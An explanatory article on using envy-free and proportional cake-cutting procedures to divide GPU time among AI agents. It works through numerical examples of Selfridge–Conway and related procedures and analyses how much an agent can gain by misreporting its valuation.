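# Can envy-free cake-cutting share compute among AI agents that misreport their preferences?

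## What does it mean to divide compute fairly, and what counts as a misreport?

Fair cake-cutting is the study of how to divide a resource among several parties who value its parts differently. The "cake" can be any resource that splits into pieces of any size, such as land, broadcasting time or time on a computer. A cake-cutting procedure gives each party instructions for cutting and choosing. The best-known procedures are proven to give any party that follows the instructions a fair share by its own valuation. Mathematicians and economists developed these procedures for people, but AI agents that share computing hardware face the same kind of problem.

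Suppose three AI agents with different owners share one machine with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI workloads) from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. Agent A has a batch of simulations and would like to finish early. Agent B has to give its owner a result by midnight, though later hours are still of some use. Agent C has little to do until new data arrive in the early morning. Each agent knows which hours it can use well, but the scheduler, the software that decides which agent gets the machine and when, has only the agents' reports to go on. Park and Kim (2026), in *Computable Fairness*, call the allocation of GPU time and similar resources among multiple agents an increasingly critical challenge, and they warn that policies built around throughput can let a few agents occupy most of a system. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) starts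 from the problem that agents' preferences are private, so the provider has to allocate based on what they report.

### The night as a cake

Mathematicians usually draw the cake as the interval from 0 to 1. Here the interval is the twelve hours of the night. A valuation assigns a number to every piece of it. Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, list the standard assumptions: no piece has negative value, a single instant is worth nothing, and valuations are additive, which means that two separate parts together are worth the sum of their values. They also set the value of the whole cake to 1 for every agent. With 100 points in place of 1, the three agents might value the night like this, each spreading its points evenly within a block:

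| Agent | 8 p.m. to midnight | Midnight to 4 a.m. | 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 70 |

Every agent has the same 100 points, however important its job. Aziz (2026), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, notes that multiplying all of an agent's values by a positive constant changes none of its comparisons, so fixing the total removes no information that a cake-cutting procedure uses. Claiming that one's job matters ten times as much as everybody else's therefore has no effect. Only a false statement about how one part of the night compares with another can change the division. The fixed total also gives the three owners equal claims. Procaccia (2013), in *Cake Cutting*, points out that half the cake may make one player much happier than it makes another, and that the usual fairness tests ignore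 such differences.

Step-by-step procedures do not require an agent to assign a numerical value to each hour. In the introduction to Barbanel's *The Geometry of Efficient Fair Division*, the mathematician Alan Taylor credits David Gale with observing that these procedures rest on three abilities. An agent must be able to divide a piece into parts it considers equal, trim a better piece until it matches a worse one, and combine preferences over separate pieces consistently. An AI agent's demand for machine time may not meet even these conditions, because half an hour may be useless to a job that needs a whole one.

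### Proportional and envy-free

An allocation is proportional if each of *n* agents gets at least 1/*n* of the total value, by its own valuation. For the three agents above, that means at least 33⅓ points each. An allocation is envy-free if no agent values another's share more than its own. That is, $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j)$ for every pair of agents *i* and *j*, where $A_i$ is agent *i*'s share and $v_i$ is its valuation.

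Suppose the scheduler gives B the evening, A the middle of the night and C the morning. B gets 60 points, A gets 35 and C gets 70, so the allocation is proportional. It is not envy-free, because A values B's evening at 40. It becomes envy-free if B stops at 11:45 p.m. and A takes the last quarter of an hour. A then values its own share and B's at 37.5 points each, B values its own share at 56.25 and A's at 33.75, and C still envies neither of them.

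An envy-free division that allocates the whole cake is also proportional. By agent *i*'s valuation, the *n* shares add up to 1, so at least one is worth 1/*n* or more, and *i*'s own share is worth at least as much as that one. With two agents, a proportional division is also envy-free, because if my share is worth at least half to me, yours is worth at most half. The first implication can fail if some of the cake is left over. A scheduler that left the machine idle all night would be envy-free but not proportional, since every agent's share would be worth 0.

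Proportionality, the weaker standard, came first. Hugo Steinhaus, a mathematician in wartime Lvov, tried to extend cut-and-choose, in which one person cuts the cake in two and the other picks a piece, to larger groups. According to the textbook chapter *Cake-Division Procedures*, he found a procedure for three people but not for four, and put the problem to some Polish colleagues. In the mid-1940s, two of them, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster, found a proportional procedure for any number of people. The physicist George Gamow and the mathematician Marvin Stern raised the standard in their 1958 puzzle book, *Puzzle-Math*. As Taylor tells it in the introduction to Barbanel's book, they noticed that cut-and-choose leaves both people with a piece at least tied for best, and asked whether any procedure could do the same for three or more. John Selfridge and John Conway each found one for three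 people around 1960. The search for an efficient procedure for larger groups lasted until Aziz's work of November 2026.

### When a cake is worth cutting

If every hour were worth the same to every agent, the scheduler could give each agent four hours without asking about their preferences. Bu, Song and Tao (2021) observe in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* that splitting uniform goods evenly is trivially envy-free and gives nobody a reason to lie.

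Equal splitting works in other cases too. The scheduler could give each agent twenty minutes of every hour. With the valuations in the table, A, B and C would then get 33⅓ points each, with no reports and no envy. But all three would do better under the repaired division above, which is worth 37.5 points to A, 56.25 to B and 70 to C. In *Dividing the Spoils*, a 1995 article in Discover, Taylor says Steinhaus was the first to state that differences in taste make fair division easier. Agents may differ over machines as well as hours. One may want the machine with the most memory, while another wants the one closest to its data.

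A second weakness of equal slices is that somebody has to know where to place them. Suppose C's data arrive at 4:40 a.m. and C can't use the machine before then. A slice from 4:00 to 4:20 is then worthless to C, and if the other slices are also badly placed, C doesn't get the promised third of the value. Bu and colleagues point out that the boundaries between separate uniform goods are fixed in advance, whereas in cake-cutting each agent reports where its own value changes and may misreport that too.

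Asking agents for their valuations is worthwhile when those valuations differ enough that the gain over equal slices outweighs the effort of asking and the harm false answers can do. Equal slices are a useful baseline for any procedure that relies on reports, because misreports can't change them.

### Two ways to ask, and how to answer falsely

A scheduler can ask every agent for a full report of its valuation and use the reports to compute a division. This is practical when valuations are simple enough to write down. Bu and colleagues assume that an agent's value per minute is constant within each of a limited number of intervals, as in the table above.

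The scheduler can instead ask one question at a time. In the standard model, which Jack Robertson and William Webb set out in a 1998 book, there are two kinds of query. In an evaluation query, the scheduler asks an agent how much a given piece is worth to it. In a cut query, the scheduler gives a starting point and a value, and the agent marks where a piece with that value would end. If the starting point is 8 p.m. and the value is a third of the whole night's, the truthful answers are 11:20 p.m. for A, about 10:13 p.m. for B, and about 4:11 a.m. for C.

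These queries are enough to run the familiar procedures. Procaccia shows that cut-and-choose needs only two. One agent reports the point that halves the cake, then the other reports what the left-hand part is worth and receives that part if its answer is at least half. Choosing a piece also amounts to answering a query, since it indicates that the agent values no other available piece more highly.

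A misreport is any cut, choice or stated valuation that does not follow from the agent's true valuation. In a full report, it might be an inflated value for the evening or a false arrival time for the data. Under queries, it might be a mark in the wrong place or the choice of a less-preferred piece. The definition includes honest errors as well as lies because the scheduler may be unable to tell them apart. Bu and colleagues note that agents can manipulate much more under queries than in a single round of simultaneous reports. Queries come in sequence, so an agent can adapt its later answers to what earlier steps have revealed about the others.

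An agent can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose the scheduler collects full reports, hands out the three blocks as before, and then moves the boundary between B and A earlier until A no longer reports envy. If A is honest, the boundary moves by fifteen minutes. If A reports 50, 25 and 25 points instead of its true 40, 35 and 25, the boundary moves by a full hour, to 11 p.m. By A's true valuation, its share is then worth 45 points instead of the 37.5 it would get by being honest, while B's share falls from 56.25 points to 45. The division is still envy-free, with B valuing its own share and A's equally at 45. An envy-free result is therefore not evidence that the agents told the truth, or that a lie did no harm.

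Conversely, an agent can be envious even when the procedure meets its specification. Bu and colleagues explain that a procedure counts as envy-free if its output is envy-free by the *reported* valuations, the only ones available to it, while whether an agent gained from a misreport depends on its *true* valuation.

A procedure is strategy-proof if no agent can ever gain by a misreport, whatever the others do. For full reports, let $f_i$ be agent *i*'s true valuation, $f'_i$ any other valuation it might state, and $M_i$ the share that the procedure gives it. The procedure is strategy-proof if, for every agent and every set of reports from the others,

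$$v_i(M_i(f_1,\dots,f_i,\dots,f_n)) \ge v_i(M_i(f_1,\dots,f'_i,\dots,f_n)).$$

This requires much more than the classical procedures guarantee. Taylor explains in the introduction to Barbanel's book that under those procedures, each player has a strategy that secures its own fair share even if all the others conspire against it. This protects an honest agent's minimum share but does not stop a dishonest agent from getting more than it would have by being honest.

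Cut-and-choose is not strategy-proof, as an example from Procaccia shows when applied to machine time. Two agents share the twelve hours. The cutter wants only the first three, and the chooser values all hours equally. If the cutter is honest, it cuts after an hour and a half, the chooser takes the longer piece, and the cutter gets half of what it wanted. If it cuts after three hours instead, the chooser still takes the longer piece, and the cutter gets everything it wanted. But the cutter has to know the chooser's preferences to lie safely, because if the chooser had wanted the same three hours, the false cut would have left the cutter with nothing of value. Procaccia reports that some authors therefore use a milder standard, which assumes that agents lie only when they are certain to gain. Cut-and-choose meets this standard, but strategy-proofness has to hold even when agents know one another's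 valuations perfectly.

### Need and value

Many rules for sharing compute ask agents to report their needs rather than their valuations. In *Credit Fairness* (2026), agents that share a common pool state their demand in every round, and strategy-proofness means that no agent benefits from misstating it. Procaccia describes users of a computing cluster who declare what one run of their task requires, such as one processor and four gigabytes of memory. A scheduler can later compare these reports with the usage log and see, for example, that a job requested four gigabytes but never used more than one.

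When B says that an evening hour is worth six times as much to it as a morning hour, it is reporting a value. Anyone can check the log to confirm that B ran its job in the evening, but not to find out what B's owner would have lost by waiting until morning. Cake-cutting procedures rely entirely on reports of value, which is the main reason to doubt that their results among people, or in theory, settle how they would work among AI agents.

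If compute is divided by need alone, agents lose much of the gain from receiving the parts they value most. *Quota Marketplace* (2026) examines rules for machine-learning training that count the chip-hours each agent receives but ignore what those hours are worth to the agent. In one of its examples, such a rule splits the two available units equally between two agents in every round, even though the agents value the rounds differently. If one agent cares almost only about the first round and the other about the second, a swap would nearly double the value each receives. *Quota Marketplace* also finds that, even under such rules, agents have an incentive to misstate their demands once values vary over time.

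Payments are the usual way to deter false reports of value. In the setting of *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, an accepted agent can be charged the lowest value it could have reported and still been accepted, so an agent that exaggerates risks paying more than the resource is worth to it. Classical cake-cutting has no payments, so a false report can be deterred only by the order of the cuts and choices and the risk that another agent takes the piece the liar wanted.

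## How do the proportional procedures and Selfridge–Conway work?

A cake-cutting procedure has rules and comes with recommended strategies. In cut-and-choose, the rules require one agent to cut the cake in two and the other to take a piece. The recommended strategies are for the cutter to cut pieces it values equally and for the chooser to take the piece it prefers. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) puts the strategies in parentheses because, strictly speaking, they are not part of the procedure.

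A scheduler can enforce the rules but not the strategies. It can reject a cut into four pieces where the rules call for three, but it can't check whether the agent that made the cut values the three pieces equally. The classical guarantees therefore cover only agents that follow the recommended strategies.

The five best-known procedures differ in how many agents they serve and in what they guarantee:

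| Procedure | Agents | Cuts | Guarantee | One unbroken piece each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose | 2 | 1 | envy-free | yes |
| Last diminisher | any number *n* | *n* − 1, if agents mark before anyone cuts | proportional | yes, if agents mark from one end |
| Dubins–Spanier | any number *n* | *n* − 1 | proportional | yes |
| Even–Paz | any number *n* | *n* − 1 | proportional | yes |
| Selfridge–Conway | 3 | at most 5 | envy-free | not always |

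To compare them, suppose that agents A, B and C share the GPU machine on another night, with the time running from hour 0 to hour 12. Each agent values the whole night at 60 points, so a fair third is 20. A's job can run at any time, B's is most useful early, and C has less use for the middle of the night. Their values in points per hour are:

| Agent | Hours 0–2 | Hours 2–4 | Hours 4–8 | Hours 8–12 |
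|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

### Two agents

If only B and C wanted the machine, they could use cut-and-choose, with B as the cutter. B would cut at hour 4, because it values the first four hours and the last eight at 30 points each. C values the first piece at 24 points and the second at 36, so it would take the second, and neither agent would want to swap.

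If the roles were reversed, C would cut at hour 6, B would take the first six hours, worth 40 points to B, and C would get 30. An honest cutter always gets exactly half by its own valuation, while the chooser usually gets more. Kyropoulou and colleagues describe a symmetric version that removes this difference. Each agent marks the point where it values the two sides equally, and the scheduler cuts midway between the marks. B marks hour 4 and C marks hour 6, so the scheduler cuts at hour 5, giving B 35 points and C 33.

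### Proportional shares for any number of agents

In Banach and Knaster's "last diminisher" procedure, one agent cuts off a piece that it values at 1/*n* of the cake. The piece then passes to each of the other agents in turn, and any agent that values it at more than 1/*n* trims it to exactly 1/*n*. The last agent to cut or trim the piece must take it and leave. The trimmings go back into the cake, and the remaining agents repeat the process until only two are left, who use cut-and-choose.

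In the example, A first cuts off hours 0–4, which it values at 20 points. B values those hours at 30, so it trims the piece to hours 0–2. C values the trimmed piece at only 12 and passes, so B takes it and leaves. A and C divide the remaining ten hours. A values them at 50 points and cuts at hour 7. C takes hours 7–12, which it values at 27, over hours 2–7, which it values at 21.

Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier proposed a moving-knife version in 1961. A referee moves a knife across the cake from left to right. The first agent to call "stop" gets everything to the left of the knife and leaves, and the referee continues with the others. An honest agent calls "stop" when the piece reaches a fair share of what remains. No computer program can watch a knife continuously and react at the exact moment, so *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* suggests asking each agent in advance where it would call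 "stop".

Kyropoulou and colleagues used the resulting version in their laboratory experiments under the name "Leftmost Leaves". With *k* agents remaining, each marks the point where it values the piece to the left at 1/*k* of the remaining cake. The agent with the leftmost mark takes the piece up to its mark and leaves.

In the first round, A marks hour 4, B marks hour 2, and C marks 3 hours 20 minutes. B leaves with hours 0–2. In the second round, A marks hour 7 and C marks hour 8, so A takes hours 2–7 and C gets the rest. B gets 20 points, A gets 25 and C gets 27, the same as under last diminisher.

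An honest agent can be sure of its 1/*n* for the following reason. Suppose *k* agents remain and the agent values the remaining cake at *R*, where *R* is at least *k*/*n*. If it leaves in this round, it gets *R*/*k*, which is at least 1/*n*. If another agent leaves, that agent's mark was no further right than its own, so the departing piece is worth at most *R*/*k* to it. The value that remains is then at least

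$$R - \frac{R}{k} = \frac{k-1}{k}\,R \ge \frac{k-1}{n}.$$

The same condition therefore holds in the next round, with one fewer agent. It holds at the start, when *k* = *n* and *R* = 1, so it holds throughout. If the honest agent is the last one remaining, it gets the whole remainder, which is worth at least 1/*n* to it. This argument does not assume that the other agents' marks are honest.

Shimon Even and Azaria Paz found a faster procedure in 1984. It splits the agents into two groups instead of removing one agent at a time. With an even number of agents, each marks the point that halves the cake by its own valuation. The scheduler cuts at the last mark among the earlier half of the agents. Those agents share the left part, and the others share the right part. Each group then repeats the process until every agent is alone with a piece. An honest agent in the early group values the left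 part at half or more because the cut is at or beyond its mark. An honest agent in the late group values the right part at half or more because the cut is at or before its mark. The average value per agent in an honest agent's group, by that agent's own valuation, therefore never falls.

With an odd number of agents, one group has one more agent than the other, and each agent marks the cake in proportion to the group sizes. With three agents, each marks off the first third, and the agent with the leftmost mark is a group of one. This is the same as the marking version of Dubins–Spanier.

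The difference appears with a fourth agent. Suppose D can use only the last four hours, at 15 points each. A fair share for each agent is now 15 points. B marks hour 4, A and C mark hour 6, and D marks hour 10. If the tie between A and C puts A in the early group, A and B share the first six hours, while C and D share the last six. B gets hours 0–2 and A gets hours 2–6, each worth 20 points to its holder. C gets the next three and a half hours, worth exactly 15 points, and D gets the last two and a half, worth 37.5.

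With four agents, Even–Paz saves only one mark, needing eight instead of the nine under Dubins–Spanier. But as Procaccia explains, the number of marks for *n* agents grows roughly with *n*² under Dubins–Spanier and with *n* log *n* under Even–Paz. A thousand agents would make about 500,000 marks under Dubins–Spanier and about 10,000 under Even–Paz. Jeff Edmonds and Kirk Pruhs later proved that no step-by-step proportional procedure can do substantially better than Even–Paz.

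### Why a fair third can still leave envy

In the three-agent example, every agent receives at least its 20 points. The agents' valuations of one another's shares are:

| Valued by | A's share (hours 2–7) | B's share (hours 0–2) | C's share (hours 7–12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| B | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| C | 21 | 12 | 27 |

B envies A, although all three agents were honest. B left after the first round, so it could not influence how A and C divided the rest. Under last diminisher, B would have envied A more if C had been the cutter in the final round. C would have cut at hour 8, A would have taken hours 2–8, and B would have valued A's share at 30 points.

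Even–Paz can also produce envy. In the four-agent example, C gets a proportional share of 15 points but values A's hours 2–6 at 18. C has no influence over how A and B divide the first half of the night.

Keeping every mark at a third of the original cake, as Procaccia does in his account of Dubins–Spanier, doesn't prevent envy either. A would then leave in the second round with hours 2–6, worth 20 points to A, and C would get the last six hours. B would value all three shares at 20 and envy nobody, but A would envy C, whose share A values at 30.

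Lindner and Rothe (2009), in *Degrees of Guaranteed Envy-Freeness in Finite Bounded Cake-Cutting Protocols*, measure how close proportional procedures come to being envy-free. They count how many comparisons between one agent's share and another's are guaranteed to be free of envy when everyone is honest. Three agents make six comparisons, two each, and the formulas for last diminisher and Even–Paz both give five out of six. Agents that stay longer never envy the first to leave, and the last two don't envy each other. The first to leave can envy at most one of the others, because if it values its own share at a third of the total, it can't value both of the other shares at more than a third. In the example, B is the first to leave and envies A.

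The fraction of comparisons guaranteed to be free of envy falls as groups grow. For ten agents, the formulas give 47 of 90 comparisons under last diminisher and 34 under Even–Paz. They also don't measure how large the envy is. Procaccia points out that with three agents, one that values its own share at exactly a third of the cake may value another's at as much as two thirds.

### From acceptable pieces to tied pieces

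Steinhaus's three-person procedure is proportional but not envy-free. Suppose A cuts the night into three pieces it values equally, hours 0–4, 4–8 and 8–12. B may pass if it values at least two of the pieces at a third of the total or more. B values them at 30, 20 and 10, so it passes. C then chooses first, B second and A last, so B envies C if C takes hours 0–4.

C values the first and last pieces at 24 each. If C takes the first, the best piece left for B is hours 4–8. B gets its third, 20 points, but envies C, whose piece it values at 30. Two acceptable pieces were enough to guarantee B a third, but to be sure of not envying C, B needs two pieces that tie for *best*, because C can take only one of them.

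Selfridge and Conway's procedure lets the second agent create such a tie. The first agent is the cutter, the second is the trimmer and the third is the chooser.

1. The cutter divides the cake into three pieces that it values equally.
2. If the trimmer values one piece above the other two, it cuts off just enough to make that piece tie with the second best. The part it cuts off, the trimmings, stays aside for now. If two pieces already tie for best, the trimmer does nothing.
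3. The chooser takes the piece it likes best.
4. The trimmer takes one of the other two. If the trimmed piece is still there, it must take that one.
5. The cutter takes the last piece. If there are no trimmings, the procedure ends here.
6. Either the trimmer or the chooser now holds the trimmed piece. The other of these two divides the trimmings into three parts that it values equally.
7. The holder of the trimmed piece picks one part first, then the cutter picks, and the agent that divided the trimmings gets the last part.

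Selfridge–Conway uses at most five cuts: two at the start, one trim and two in the trimmings. Procaccia puts the number of queries below 20, and a set of course slides titled *Cake Cutting* gives it as 14.

Suppose A is the cutter, B the trimmer and C the chooser. A cuts at hours 4 and 8. B values the three pieces at 30, 20 and 10, so it cuts hour 0–1, worth 10 points, off the first. This leaves hours 1–4, worth 20. C now values the pieces at 18, 12 and 24, and it takes hours 8–12. The trimmed piece is still available, so B must take it, and A gets hours 4–8.

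The first hour remains. B holds the trimmed piece, so C divides the trimmings. Each agent has a constant value per minute within that hour, and C's three equal parts last twenty minutes each. B picks first, then A, then C. Each part is worth 1.67 points to A, 3.33 to B and 2 to C. The final valuations are:

| Valued by | A's share (hours 4–8 and 20 minutes) | B's share (hours 1–4 and 20 minutes) | C's share (hours 8–12 and 20 minutes) |
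|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.67 | 16.67 | 21.67 |
| B | 23.33 | 23.33 | 13.33 |
| C | 14 | 20 | 26 |

No agent values another's share above its own. Compared with Dubins–Spanier, B gains 3.33 points, A loses 3.33 and C loses 1, so removing B's envy reduces the total from 72 points to 71.

It has also broken up the shares of A and C, who each have to use the machine at two separate times. B can pick the last twenty minutes of the first hour, which run straight into its main piece. Walter Stromquist's 1980 procedure for three agents avoids split shares by using four moving knives. A referee moves one knife from left to right, while each agent keeps a knife at the point that, by its own valuation, halves the cake to the right of the referee's knife. The first agent to call "stop" gets everything to the left of the referee's knife, and the middle of the agents' three knives divides the rest between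 the other two.

An honest agent calls out when the left-hand piece becomes as good as the better of the two pieces that would result on the right. In the example, B calls out at 2 hours 40 minutes, and A's knife, the middle one, cuts at 7 hours 20 minutes. B gets 23.33 points and C gets 26, as under Selfridge–Conway, while A gets 23.33 instead of 21.67. Each agent gets one unbroken piece, and there is still no envy. The Selfridge–Conway division was therefore not efficient, since A could have had more without the others getting less.

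The drawback is that the agents have to watch the knives continuously. For valuations as simple as these, a scheduler with full reports could calculate where the knives stop. But Stromquist later proved that no finite procedure can guarantee three agents an envy-free division in which each gets a single piece, whatever their valuations.

### Why an honest agent envies nobody

The Selfridge–Conway guarantee holds for any honest agent, even if the other two are dishonest and work together. The proof covers one honest agent at a time and assumes only that the other two make moves the rules allow.

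The chooser picks first from the three main pieces, so it gets one that it values at least as highly as either of the others. If it takes the trimmed piece, it also picks first from the trimmings. Otherwise, it divides the trimmings into parts that it values equally, so the part left for it is worth as much to it as the others. It therefore envies nobody at either stage and, because valuations are additive, envies nobody's total share.

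An honest trimmer creates a tie for best between two pieces, however unequal the cutter's pieces were. The chooser can take only one of them, so at least one is left for the trimmer. If the trimmed piece remains, the rules require the trimmer to take it, but it is one of the two tied for best. Like the chooser, the trimmer then either divides the trimmings or picks first from them, so it envies nobody.

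The trimmed piece always goes to one of the other two agents, which protects the cutter even though it gets the last main piece and neither divides the trimmings nor picks first from them. The cutter therefore receives an untrimmed piece, which it values at exactly a third of the cake. By the cutter's valuation, the agent with the other untrimmed piece also starts with a third, and the cutter picks from the trimmings before that agent does.

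That leaves the holder of the trimmed piece, which picks before the cutter and may get a much better part of the trimmings. But even if this agent received *all* of the trimmings, it would only have put one of the cutter's original pieces back together. That piece was worth a third to the cutter, and the cutter already has a third. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor called this an irrevocable advantage. Aziz and Mackenzie (2016), in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol*, call it domination and define it for any agents *i* and *j*. If $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the pieces they hold so far and $R$ is the cake that nobody has received yet, then *i* dominates *j* when

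$$V_i(X_i) \ge V_i(X_j) + V_i(R).$$

In the example, A values its own four hours at 20, the same as B's trimmed piece (15) and the trimmings (5) together. This also explains the order of picking in the last step. When three agents pick from three parts, the second may envy the first. The procedure therefore has A, the cutter, pick second, right after B, the one agent A cannot envy.

Suppose B and C try to exploit this by working against A. A cuts honestly, and B trims three hours off the middle piece, leaving only hours 7–8. C takes hours 0–4, B has to take the single hour, and A gets hours 8–12. C then divides the three hours of trimmings into a part of 2 hours 58 minutes and two parts of one minute each. B picks the long part and A gets a minute. A now has 20.08 points, which is less than the 21.67 it would have had under honest play but still more than a third of the total by its own valuation.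 It values B's share at 19.83 and C's at 20.08, so it envies neither.

Aziz and Mackenzie state that under an envy-free procedure, an honest agent will not be envious even if the others misreport. An agent that lies consistently gives the same answers as an honest agent with a different valuation would, and the procedure must leave the honest agent free of envy for every combination of valuations. For the same reason, a proportional procedure guarantees an honest agent its 1/*n* share even when others lie. It does not guarantee that the agent will be free of envy, even when everyone is honest.

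This is a considerable advantage for a scheduler that can't verify reports of value, because it can protect honest agents without finding out which others are lying. The scheduler must still apply the rules correctly. If it let the trimmer refuse the trimmed piece, for example, the cutter might have to take that piece and would then lose its protection.

Software can check whether some procedures are envy-free. An earlier project created Slice, a programming language for cake-cutting procedures, and translated the claim that a procedure is envy-free into a logical formula for an automatic solver to test. According to *Verifying Cake-Cutting, Faster* (2024), that method could handle only some three-agent procedures and could not confirm that the agents' pieces don't overlap. The newer work adds a check for overlaps and reduces the test for envy to a simpler problem in linear arithmetic. These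 checks apply to the procedure as written and can't show whether an agent's cuts match its true valuation.

An agent also has to know its own valuation well enough to follow the strategy, because it loses the guarantee whether it departs from the strategy by mistake or by lying. If A misjudged its needs and cut at hours 4 and 9, the pieces would be worth 20, 25 and 15 points to it. If B and C were honest, C would take the trimmed first piece, B the second, and A would get hours 9–12. Even with its part of the trimmings, A would have only 16.25 points, and it would value B's share at 26.25.

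Kyropoulou and colleagues prove, however, that a single agent can sometimes get more from Selfridge–Conway by misreporting than by being honest, although it then envies another agent. The procedure is therefore not strategy-proof in the usual sense. Lindner and Rothe call it strategy-proof because it meets a weaker definition, which requires only that a cheater lose its own guarantee while the honest agents keep theirs.

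## What can an agent gain by misreporting, and who is harmed?

The cutter, A, values every hour of the twelve-hour night equally, so it cares only about how much time it gets. If all three agents follow the recommended strategies of Selfridge–Conway, A gets 21.67 of its 60 points. It can get more if it knows that B most wants the early hours and that C has the least use for hours 4–8.

An honest A cuts at hours 4 and 8. Suppose it cuts at 3 hours and at 7 hours 48 minutes instead. The three pieces are then worth 15, 24 and 21 points to A, 25, 24 and 11 to B, and 18, 17.4 and 24.6 to C. B trims six minutes off the first piece so that it is worth 24 points to B. C takes the last piece, B must take the trimmed one under the rules, and A gets the middle piece, the longest of the three. C divides the trimmings into three two-minute parts, and A finishes with 24.17 points.

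A deliberately makes the second cut twelve minutes before hour 8. If A cut at hour 8, B would value the first two pieces equally, trim nothing and be free to take the middle one. The earlier cut makes B trim the first piece, and B then has to take it. That requirement protects an honest cutter, but here it helps A gain by misreporting.

A can go further by cutting at 3 hours 9 minutes and 8 hours 33 minutes. B then trims 45 seconds off the first piece, C still takes the last piece, and A gets almost five and a half hours.

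| A's cuts | A gets | B gets | C gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 and 8:00 (honest) | 21.67 | 23.33 | 26.00 | 71.00 |
| 3:00 and 7:48 | 24.17 | 24.33 | 24.80 | 73.30 |
| 3:09 and 8:33 | 27.02 | 25.67 | 20.73 | 73.41 |

No agent envies another in any of the three rows. B gains from A's misreport, and the total rises. Only C loses, and the bolder cuts leave it with barely more than the 20 points that the procedure guarantees an honest agent. That guarantee limits the harm, but a well-informed cutter can still deprive an honest agent of anything above a third of the cake.

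By misreporting, A gives up its own guarantee. Suppose A has misjudged B, which values all hours equally. After the cuts at 3:00 and 7:48, B trims the middle piece and keeps it, C takes the last piece, and A gets the first, worth 15 points. A's share of the trimmings raises its total to 16, but honest cuts would have secured 20. If these are the only two possibilities, A either gains 2.5 points or loses 4, so the false cut raises its average score only if A is more than 62 percent sure of B's valuation. The bolder cuts leave even less room for error. C prefers the last piece to the middle one by just 0.3 points, and if A has overestimated C's interest in the last piece by 2 percent, C takes the middle piece and A gets the last, worth 17.25.

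### How large the gain can be

Kyropoulou and colleagues measure how much an agent can gain by misreporting. They call a procedure ε-strategy-proof if no misreport can improve an agent's share by more than ε, with the whole cake worth 1. They prove that cut-and-choose in both its versions, last diminisher, Dubins–Spanier, Even–Paz and Selfridge–Conway are all (1 − 1/*n*)-strategy-proof for *n* agents, and that the bound can't be lowered for any of them. No larger gain is possible, because an honest agent gets at least 1/*n* and no agent can get more than 1. Each procedure therefore has cases in which an agent would get only 1/*n* by reporting honestly but could get the whole cake by lying.

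The paper's example for Selfridge–Conway has three agents that want entirely different things. When it is applied to the night, A wants only hours 0–4, B only hours 4–8 and C only hours 8–12. An honest A has to cut at 1:20 and 2:40, dividing its own four hours into thirds. The last piece then contains everything B and C want. B trims it until it is worth nothing to B, like the other two pieces, so only a sliver before hour 4 remains. C is indifferent between the three main pieces and takes the first. B takes the sliver, and A gets the piece from 1:20 to 2:40. C then divides the trimmings, and B picks the part that contains all of hours 4–8. The other parts contain nothing A values, so A finishes with exactly a third of what it wanted.

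If A cuts at hours 4 and 8 instead, it gets everything it wanted. B trims the middle piece down to a worthless sliver, C takes the last piece, B has to take the sliver, and A keeps hours 0–4. A's and C's shares both rise from 1/3 to 1, but B's may fall. The hours B wanted are now in the trimmings, which C divides into three parts without caring where the cuts fall. B picks first, but if C makes the parts equally long, B's share is 1/3, down from 1 when A was honest.

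The proportional procedures fail in a simpler way. Under Dubins–Spanier, an honest A would mark 1:20 and receive only a third of the hours it wants, although nobody else wants any of them. If A marked 4:00 instead, it would receive all the hours it wants, because its mark would still come before B's at 5:20 and C's at 9:20.

These valuations are extreme, and agents with such different tastes hardly need a cake-cutting procedure. In the first example, A's bolder lie gained 5.35 points, or about 9 percent of the cake, compared with a theoretical maximum gain of 67 percent.

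### A liar that envies

In A's two misreports above, the liar envied nobody. The example that Kyropoulou and colleagues use to prove that a liar can gain and still be envious divides the cake into six blocks. In points out of 60, the valuations are:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Trimmer and chooser | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

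An honest cutter makes three pieces of two blocks each. Every agent values each piece at 20, so no one trims and each agent gets a third.

The cutter's best misreport is to make one piece of blocks 1–4, one of block 5 and one of block 6. The trimmer cuts off blocks 1 and 2, which leaves blocks 3 and 4 tied with block 5. The two honest agents take those pieces, leaving block 6 for the cutter. The trimmings consist of three parts that the honest agents value equally but that are worth 0, 6.67 and 13.33 points to the cutter. If the holder of the trimmed piece happens to pick the part worth 13.33, the cutter gets the one worth 6.67. The cutter then has 26.67 points, or 4/9 of the cake instead of 1/3, but values that agent's share at 33.33, or 5/9.

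Normally, the cutter does not envy the holder of the trimmed piece because it has cut three pieces that it values equally. Here, the cutter valued that piece at two thirds of the cake before the trim, so this protection did not apply.

Both honest agents also finish with 26.67 points. The lie makes every agent better off than under honest play, but it leaves the liar, and only the liar, envious. In the twelve-hour example, A's lies hurt C without causing any envy, so envy is a poor guide to harm.

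### When every agent is strategic

So far only one agent has misreported. If all of them do, the usual way to predict the result is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium also requires the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point the procedure could reach, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out.

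Cut-and-choose has an equilibrium in which the division is still envy-free. If B is the cutter and knows C's valuation, it cuts at hour 6, where C values both sides at 30. C takes the later side, and B gets 40 points. Under honest play, B would have had 30 and C 36, so the advantage moves from the chooser to the cutter.

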